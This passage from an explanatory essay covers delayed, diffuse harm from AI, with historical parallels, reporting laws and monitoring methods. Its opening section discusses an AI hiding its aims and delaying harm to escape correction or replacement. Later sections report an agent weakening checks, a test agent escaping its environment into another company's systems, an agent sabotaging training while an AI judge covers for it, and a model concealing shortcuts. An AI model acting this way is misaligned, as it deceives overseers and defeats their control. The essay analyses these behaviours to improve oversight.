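None of these arguments requires an AI system to intend harm. Selection can favor products with delayed harm even if neither the developer nor the product aims for it. A separate concern is that a system might delay harm deliberately. If it expected people to correct it for visible harm, it would have a reason to prefer effects that appeared late, when correction was harder.

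In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, Yampolskiy argues that a hostile and very advanced AI might behave well for years while people came to depend on it. It could wait that long because it would not age.

This assumes a lot about the system. It must have aims that conflict with what its overseers want and extend far beyond its current task. It must also understand that people are watching, predict what they would notice, keep to a plan for years, and care enough about the distant future to wait.

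Whether a system gains by waiting depends heavily on its patience. If it values an outcome 10% less for each year of delay, a result 20 years away is worth about 12% of the same result today, so waiting is better only if it makes success more than eight times as likely. At 1% a year, waiting 20 years is better if it makes success 23% more likely.

*Can the AI afford to wait* objects that waiting could be risky for the system, so it might try to seize power earlier, while it was less capable. For example, its developer might replace it with a system that had different aims. If the chance of that were one in five each year, the system would have only about a 1% chance of lasting 20 years. An early attempt would probably be easier for people to notice and stop than a late one. A system that expected its successors to share its aims would have less reason to hurry.

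Another objection is that AI systems may not seek power at all. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers the opposing argument that power is useful for almost any goal, so a highly capable system with the wrong goals would probably try to gain it. The paper takes this argument seriously but also sees some merit in the objections, such as that a system might be content with limited power and that building specialised systems has benefits. It concludes that settling the matter would take extensive evidence.

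Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem. They acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but expect advances in AI to improve detection as well. Developers can examine a system's internal workings, which gives them an advantage over it. Training methods that reward only the current step, such as MONA, should also reduce a system's incentive to plan far ahead.

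None of these works reports a system that deliberately postponed harm for years. But good behaviour is weak evidence against the possibility, because a system waiting to do harm would behave like a harmless one until it acted. Better evidence would be a reliable finding that a system had no long-term aims or could not keep to a plan from one task to the next.

### Asbestos, leaded petrol and the ozone layer

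Past cases are evidence about the general claims that societies correct slow harms and that they do so too late, though they can't show what AI will do. The table gives approximate dates for three well-known cases. CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) are gases that were once common in spray cans and refrigerators.

| | Early warning | First major restrictions | Ban on most remaining uses | Years from warning to ban |
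|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in Britain | 1898 | 1931 | 1999 | 101 |
| Leaded petrol in the US | 1925 | 1973 | 1996 | 71 |
| CFCs in richer countries | 1974 | 1978 (US spray cans), 1987 (treaty) | 1996 | 22 |

In 1898 the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. In 1930 a government study found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers it examined. Dust controls introduced a year later covered parts of the asbestos industry but not the many builders who handled its products. Strong evidence linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, in 1960. Mesothelioma usually takes 30 years or more to develop, and it was still killing more than 2,000 people a year in Britain in the early 2020s, over two decades after the final ban.

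Latency explains part of that delay, but Britain kept using asbestos for almost 40 years after researchers linked it to mesothelioma. Asbestos was cheap and fireproof, whole industries relied on it, and some manufacturers hid evidence of harm. This supports the view that people can fail to act on a known harm for decades.

Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923 because lead made engines run more smoothly. In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of acute poisoning from the additive. Several places banned it, and the manufacturer suspended sales the following spring. At a government conference in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that slow poisoning from exhaust fumes would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public realised the danger.

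An expert committee then examined 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers. The committee found no good reason for a ban, but warned that longer or wider use might reveal harm and asked for further study. Sales resumed in 1926, and for decades the industry paid for much of the research. Visible deaths had stopped sales within months, but the slow harm continued for about 50 years.

That harm was also diffuse. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth scored a few points lower on intelligence tests, although none had symptoms of poisoning. No parent could have noticed such a difference. By then, partly through luck, American drivers were already switching to unleaded petrol. One reason was that lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers had begun fitting to reduce other pollution. The average amount of lead in Americans'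 blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them down and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed the damage. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut CFC production. They later strengthened the treaty to require a full phase-out.

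Henderson's prediction was early too, so being early wasn't enough by itself. Molina and Rowland had described a chemical process that other scientists could test in the laboratory and look for in the atmosphere. The British station had been measuring ozone since the 1950s, so it had a record from before most of the damage. A small number of companies made CFCs, and substitutes were becoming available. Ultraviolet light threatened rich and poor alike, which gave powerful people a reason to act.

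Even so, the prediction left out the reactions on icy clouds that made the loss over Antarctica so severe, and a binding worldwide cut came only after scientists had seen that loss. Because CFCs last for decades, scientists don't expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level until about 2066.

These cases support Jedlička, and also Narayanan and Kapoor, in one respect, because all three societies eventually corrected the harm. They also support the warnings about delay from Kulveit and colleagues and from Kasirzadeh. But they can't test the most worrying part of either warning, because neither asbestos nor CFCs weakened voters, courts or scientists, and lead left them able to act, although it probably lowered some people's intelligence. As with the medicines, the comparison also leaves out any harm that nobody recognised.

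Arguments about slow harm from AI resemble Henderson's warning more than Molina and Rowland's. The process they describe is plausible, but nobody can reproduce a society's loss of influence over its government in a laboratory. Researchers could still collect the equivalent of the Antarctic record if, before AI does most work, they measure how governments respond to citizens and how quickly countries recover from shocks.

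## What monitoring could catch slow-acting harm from AI

By late 2026, the EU, California, New York and the White House all had rules or agreements under which AI developers report harm or let outsiders check their work. Most of these cover harm that happens on a particular date and has a known or suspected cause. Slow, diffuse harm often has neither, so developers would seldom have to report it.

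### Which harms developers have to report

The EU's AI Act contains the broadest of these duties. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will have to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. This requirement was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

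Under the legal text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, a provider must report a harm as soon as it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. This helps with slow harm because the 15 days can start even ten years after the exposure. But slow harm is hard to trace to a cause, and a provider that doesn't look for a link may never have anything to report.

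The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a malfunction as the cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it, or probably would not have. Diffuse harm can fail this test in every individual case. Suppose a product raises the risk of an illness from 1.0% to 1.1%. Ten of every 11 people who fall ill would have done so anyway, so the chance that the product caused any particular case is only 9%. If a product multiplies a risk by *RR*, the share of cases it causes is

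(RR − 1) / RR

This is more than half only if *RR* is above 2. The painkiller rofecoxib had a relative risk of 1.92 in its decisive trial, which gives 48%, just short of half.

The draft also describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, such as a drop in accuracy. A companion chatbot that worked as intended but left people lonelier would involve no deviation. The OECD's wider definition, which the European Commission quotes in a footnote, includes harm from the ordinary use of a system and harm that arises from a "circumstance" rather than an event.

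The EU rules are better suited to discrimination. The draft limits reports about fundamental rights to significant, large-scale breaches, and one of its examples is recruitment software that excludes people by ethnicity or gender. A provider that found such a pattern across thousands of applications would have to report it, even if no single rejection proved discrimination.

Separate EU rules cover the most advanced general-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chatbots. The European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them in August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can comply by signing a voluntary code, the Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Signatories agree to monitor a model's effects after release, for example by collecting user feedback and supporting outside research, and to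 report serious harm to mental or physical health.

Of all these rules, the code comes closest to covering slow harm, but it has two large gaps. First, it applies to "systemic risks", which the appendix in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* limits to risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Loneliness caused by a warm, flattering chatbot might not qualify, since much weaker models can behave the same way. Second, every signatory has to assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but public mental health is only one of many examples that signatories consider when they draw up the rest of their list.

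The other gap is that monitoring under the code ends when the developer retires the model. If a model is on the market for one year and causes a harm that takes two years to appear, monitoring ends a year before the first case.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in "a single incident". The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A product that caused 5,000 deaths one at a time would not meet this definition. The law does require one kind of early warning. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt.

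New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 with very similar definitions and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. From 2028 a state office will report on these incidents in aggregate. Pooling cases is a good way to find diffuse harm, but the office will receive only the cases that developers recognise as critical safety incidents.

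The White House said on 3 December 2026 that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but will learn about slow harm only if someone is measuring it. Public incident databases also depend on someone noticing the harm.

The table shows how the legal rules and the code would probably treat three possible harms.

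| | Hiring software ranks one ethnic group slightly lower | A chatbot makes its users slightly lonelier | Software weakens doctors' skill at colonoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Reportable once the provider finds it | Not reportable, because slight loneliness is not a serious illness | Not reportable, because medical-device rules apply instead |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Possibly reportable, if the software uses an advanced model | Unlikely to be reportable | Unlikely to be reportable |
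| California and New York | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |

### Four things drug surveillance needs

Incident-reporting rules cover harms that someone has already noticed. Drug-safety researchers can find unnoticed harms by comparing large groups of people, but they need to know who took the drug and what happened to them, and they need an unexposed comparison group and a product that stays the same. These four conditions are harder to meet for AI.

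Developers' logs are detailed, but they may not capture all of a person's exposure to AI. One person may use several chatbots, share an account, or use AI inside other software without realising it. A job applicant may never learn that software ranked them. Logs may also disappear. Signatories to the EU code recognise in a recital that information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before they become aware of it. They agree to keep incident records for at least five years, but that minimum is too short for a harm like the cancers caused by DES.

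Many studies would need only a record of the product, version, dates and hours of use, without the conversations. Developers could keep this much smaller record for decades at little cost.

**Outcomes.** If a chatbot made people depressed or weakened students' writing, the evidence would be in medical records or exam results. The developer has neither, and hospitals and schools usually don't know who used the chatbot. An independent body could link the developer's usage records to the medical and exam records, or researchers could recruit users and question them directly.

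Even if few people avoid AI altogether, researchers can compare people who started using it at different times or who used different versions. The British trial of warm and cold chatbots compared versions, but its random comparison could measure only the effect of warmth. To measure the effect of chatbots as a whole, researchers need an unexposed group or good measurements from before people started using them.

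Developers often replace a model within months, so researchers looking for slow-acting harm could study features that persist from one model to the next, such as a warm manner or a memory of past conversations. These studies would also need fewer people. Compared with a study in which every version is harmful, a study needs 100 times as many people if only one version in ten is harmful and nobody knows who used which, as with the contaminated valsartan tablets. It needs only four times as many if the cause is a feature that half the versions share. Developers could also archive retired models so that researchers could test them if a harm appeared later.

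### Eight candidate methods

| Method | Harm it could catch | Cost | Privacy burden | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure registry linked to health, education or work records | Delayed harm that institutions already record | Moderate | High | Harm that nobody records, and differences between users and non-users |
| Holdout group or staggered release | Diffuse harm that appears while some people are still waiting | Delayed benefits for those people | Low | Harm that appears after everyone has the product |
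| Long-term user panel | Gradual change in well-being, relationships or beliefs | High | Moderate, with consent | People who drop out or never join |
| Repeated skill tests without AI | Loss of a known skill | Moderate | Moderate, since scores could affect careers | Skills that nobody thinks to test |
| Leading indicators | Familiar kinds of harm at an early stage | Low, after slow and expensive validation | High if they come from conversations | Harm that arises by another route |
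| Prediction from mechanism | Harm whose cause people understand, even before release | Low | Very low | Unknown mechanisms |
| Audits of long action sequences | An agent's gradual gain in access, or gradual weakening of checks | Moderate | Moderate | Effects outside the logs |
| Slower rollout that people can reverse | None directly, but it limits how many people any harm reaches | Delayed benefits for most people | None | Harm that takes longer than the pauses |

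### Comparing users with other people

A registry is easiest to run where an institution supplies the AI. A hospital knows which doctors have the software and what they found, and a school knows which classes have an AI tutor and how their students did in exams. Registries of people who choose their own chatbot would be harder to interpret, because people who are already lonely may use chatbots more.

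Random assignment deals with that problem, which is why holdout groups are valuable. But a company can withhold only its own product. Suppose 80% of the people who are offered a chatbot use it, while 30% of the holdout group use a rival with the same effects. The groups differ in exposure by only 50 percentage points, so the measured effect is half the true one, and the study needs four times as many people to detect it.

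Withholding a feature would often be easier. A company could give a random 5% of users a version without long-term memory for two years and compare their well-being with everyone else's. The other 95% would lose nothing, and a rival chatbot would affect the comparison less if few of the 5% switched to it.

In a staggered release, different regions or groups receive the product at different times. If the gap is six months, researchers can look for harm that appears within six months. After that, they can compare people who have used the product for two years with people who have used it for a year and a half, but the difference is likely to be small.

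A panel follows the same people for years and asks about things that no institution records, such as loneliness. For an outcome on a scale, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

15.7 / d²

where *d* is the difference in standard deviations, at the usual 80% power and 5% significance. A difference of 0.05 requires about 6,300 people per group. If 5% dropped out each year, researchers who wanted that many after five years would have to start with about 8,100 per group. But a survey of Character.AI users kept only 37% of its participants for one year. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit 17,000 per group to have 6,300 left after a single year. Paying people to stay would reduce the losses, and is one reason that panels are expensive.

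### Testing skills without AI

The Polish colonoscopy study gives a realistic example of the numbers involved. After the centres introduced AI software, doctors working without it found adenomas in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4%. For two groups of equal size, the formula for comparing two proportions gives

n = [1.960 × 0.6156 + 0.842 × 0.6141]² / 0.06² ≈ 2.971 / 0.0036 ≈ 825

Researchers therefore need about 825 colonoscopies in each group. The Polish study had 795 and 648, which gave it roughly a 75% chance of detecting a fall of that size. For a fall of one percentage point, from 28.4% to 27.4%,

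n = [1.960 × 0.6343 + 0.842 × 0.6342]² / 0.01² ≈ 3.159 / 0.0001 ≈ 31,600

The last column below shows how long the four Polish centres would take to do that many colonoscopies without AI, at the rate they did them after introducing AI.

| Fall from 28.4% | Colonoscopies needed in each group | Time to collect one group |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 825 | 4 months |
| 3 points | 3,430 | 16 months |
| 2 points | 7,810 | 3 years |
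| 1 point | 31,600 | 12 years |

Even a one-percentage-point fall would mean that doctors missed adenomas in 10,000 more patients per million colonoscopies.

These figures assume that each colonoscopy is independent of the others. But some doctors are better than others, so 34 results from one doctor are less informative than 34 results from different doctors. Suppose 2% of the variation in results comes from differences between doctors, and researchers randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The numbers needed then rise by a factor of 1 + (34 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.66. Detecting a six-point fall would require about 40 doctors in each group, and detecting a one-point fall about 1,500. The larger study would be too big for a single hospital, but a national screening programme might be able to run it.

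Hospitals could make such tests routine by switching the software off on a few randomly chosen days each month, but patients on those days would miss any benefit from the AI. Trainees who have always worked with AI have no earlier score, so researchers would have to compare them with people who trained without it, and there may soon be very few of those.

### Looking for earlier warnings

Williams and colleagues want developers of mental health chatbots to copy the way human therapists are supervised. A supervisor meets regularly with a therapist to discuss how patients are progressing. A developer would follow each user's conversations over weeks and months, look for signs of growing dependency or worsening beliefs, and have a procedure for reporting and acting on them. Williams and colleagues cite early work on detecting a series of answers that each seem supportive but together sustain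 a person's psychological problem.

But nobody has yet shown which patterns predict later harm. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night may be becoming dependent or getting through a bereavement. To find out, researchers would have to follow both kinds of user, so using a leading indicator would still require a panel.

Once developers have a good indicator, they should avoid training against it directly. Google's accidental penalty made a model mention shortcuts less but did not make it take fewer shortcuts. If developers penalised a chatbot for signs of dependency, it might likewise learn to avoid the signs, for example by telling people to see their friends while still encouraging them to come back every night.

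Some diffuse harms appear quickly, and an overseer can find them by looking at many decisions together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes overseers who correct single outputs as they appear from those who look for patterns in aggregate data over days or weeks. It calls the second kind of work systemic oversight, and one example is checking whether decisions are fair to different groups. Suppose hiring software shortlists 30% of one group and 27% of an equally qualified group. Detecting the difference takes about 3,550 applicants from each group, which a system screening 1,000 from each per week would reach in less than a month. Weeks of data would not reveal a harm that takes years to appear, so someone would have to keep the data and check again later.

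An AI agent's actions during a long task can look harmless when viewed one at a time. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, imagines an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent might loosen an accuracy check so that the simulation finishes, then drop a diagnostic that keeps reporting a problem. An auditor who reads the whole sequence can ask whether the agent is gaining access, weakening checks or making its work harder to reconstruct and undo.

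Such sequences can be very long. In July 2026 an agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company that later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions. Reading them at ten seconds each would take a person about 49 hours, so AI systems will probably have to do most of this reading. These AI reviewers may miss the same things as the agent, or side with it. DeBardeleben describes an Anthropic simulation in which an agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed, and an AI judge that shared its objection chose not to report the sabotage. He recommends reviewers with different information and a different task from the agent's, and ideally a different design.

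Of the eight methods, only prediction from mechanism can identify a harm before anyone is exposed. Makers of health products usually have to explain how the product works on the body. Williams and colleagues propose an equivalent for AI in healthcare, which they call alignment plausibility. A developer would specify the values its system should follow, show how training instils them, and describe how it will detect problems after release. Evidence from before and after release would have to support each part.

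This would force developers to explain why a chatbot that earns high ratings should also be good for people in the long run. But Williams and colleagues admit that the science for judging these explanations is much less mature than physiology. Even scientists with a good understanding of their field can miss a mechanism. For example, the chemists who predicted ozone loss missed the reactions on icy clouds.

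For effects on whole societies, Paz suggests simulating how companies and other institutions might adapt to a new rule before a government adopts it. The simulations would be too simplified to predict what will happen, so their purpose would be to find possible side effects.

### Slowing the rollout and keeping a way back

Slower growth helps even if nobody knows what harm to look for. Suppose a product starts with 100,000 users and injures 1% of its users after two years. If use doubles every six months until the first injuries appear, about 16,000 people will eventually be injured. If the developer limits the product to the first 100,000 users for those two years, about 1,000 will be. But if the injuries took three years to appear, the developer would lift the limit before seeing any, perhaps more confident that the product was safe.

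The European Commission's code includes gradual expansion among its examples of safety measures, and makes withdrawal or recall an option when a model's risks become unacceptable. It also calls for developers to describe in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for releasing a model would no longer hold. A developer could use this to commit to a long-term measure, for example by promising to remove a companionship feature if a two-year panel found that loneliness had risen by more than a stated amount. That commitment would make a bad result harder to explain away.

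A developer can withdraw a model within about a day if it runs on the developer's own computers, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Withdrawal becomes harder once people rely on the product, so a hospital that wants to be able to switch off its AI has to keep enough doctors who can work without it. For agents, DeBardeleben recommends reversible actions wherever possible and a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the agent itself.

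### Objections to more monitoring

A large monitoring programme will produce many false alarms. Suppose researchers test 1,000 possible harms, of which ten are real, with 80% power and a 5% significance level. They will detect about eight of the real harms and raise about 50 false alarms. With a 0.5% significance level and the same data, they will raise about five false alarms but detect only about five of the real harms. No threshold avoids both errors, so an alarm should usually lead to a second study with new data rather than immediate withdrawal. Follow-up costs money and may find nothing, as in the European pilot that searched British medical records.

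Delaying a useful product to study it deprives people of its benefits in the meantime. Suppose a product is worth one unit a year to each user, and a regulator delays it for two years. If the product is harmful, it will do the average user 20 units of harm, and the study has an 80% chance of detecting this. Each user loses two units to the delay, but if the product is harmful, the study prevents an average of 16 units of harm. The delay is worthwhile if the chance that the product is harmful is more than 2/16, or 12.5%, which would be a pessimistic estimate for most software. A small holdout group is easier to justify, because everyone else gets the product immediately.

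Linking people's chatbot use to their medical records could itself cause harm. A leak would be serious, and people might stop confiding in chatbots or doctors. To reduce these risks, an independent body could hold the linked data, give researchers only totals for large groups, and never see the conversations. Monitoring for dependency is more intrusive because it requires reading conversations, so it should probably require consent. People who consent may differ from those who don't, which would make the results less reliable, but that seems acceptable.

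**Companies hold the data.** Under the EU code, signatories give independent evaluators access to their models and generally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. But slow harm shows up in users, and evaluators who only have the model can't see what has happened to those users. The code suggests supporting outside research on a model's effects, but only as one of several ways to monitor it. Anthropic's staff could help study 1.5 million conversations with Claude because their company had them, and outsiders could not easily repeat the work.

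DeBardeleben's principle that whoever proposes an action should not be its only reviewer also applies to companies. Governments could require developers to deposit basic exposure records with an independent body. New York's new office may already have some power to do this, since it can make rules requiring more reporting.

Companies may also adapt to whatever regulators measure. Paz expects firms to reduce their formal exposure to a rule instead of reducing the harm, for instance by splitting up a product or passing the risk to customers. If regulators judged chatbots by a loneliness questionnaire, a developer might find ways to improve the answers without making users less lonely. Using several measures and keeping some secret would make this harder.

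### Harms that would still be found too late

Even if governments and companies used all eight methods, they would probably find some harms too late, such as a small increase in a common illness 20 years after exposure. To detect that increase, researchers would need to study very large groups and have a record of who used which product in the 2020s. By then, almost everyone might have used the product, leaving few non-users for comparison.

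Monitoring would also come too late for the first people affected by a harm that becomes irreversible before its first sign. Suppose that relying on a chatbot at 14 permanently affected how people formed relationships as adults. Monitoring could protect children born later, but not the teenagers who used chatbots before anyone knew. If a product reaches most teenagers within two or three years, the harm could become irreversible for almost a whole generation before the first warning.

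Some effects would reach people who never used AI, so comparing them with users could miss the harm. Someone who avoids chatbots still competes for the same jobs and lives under the same government. Countries that adopt AI at different speeds offer some comparison, but they are few, differ in many other ways and influence one another. If AI weakened the institutions that would have to respond, those institutions might detect the harm but be unable to stop it. An AI system that deliberately waited to cause harm could pass every test of outcomes until it acted.

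For these harms, the only protection is precaution before release. Nobody can prove that a product will never cause late harm, so precaution can't depend on such proof. But developers and regulators can be stricter when a plausible harm would be irreversible and most people would be exposed before it appeared. In the EU code's recitals, signatories accept that precaution is particularly important where scientific evidence is incomplete, and that they should consider the speed of AI adoption when identifying risks.

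Precaution also gives up much less when the benefit is doubtful. A 1953 trial showed that DES did not prevent miscarriages. Nobody could have known about the cancers then, but doctors could have stopped prescribing it without depriving their patients of any benefit. A developer could apply the same reasoning to a feature that keeps people talking to a chatbot for longer but has no demonstrated benefit for them.
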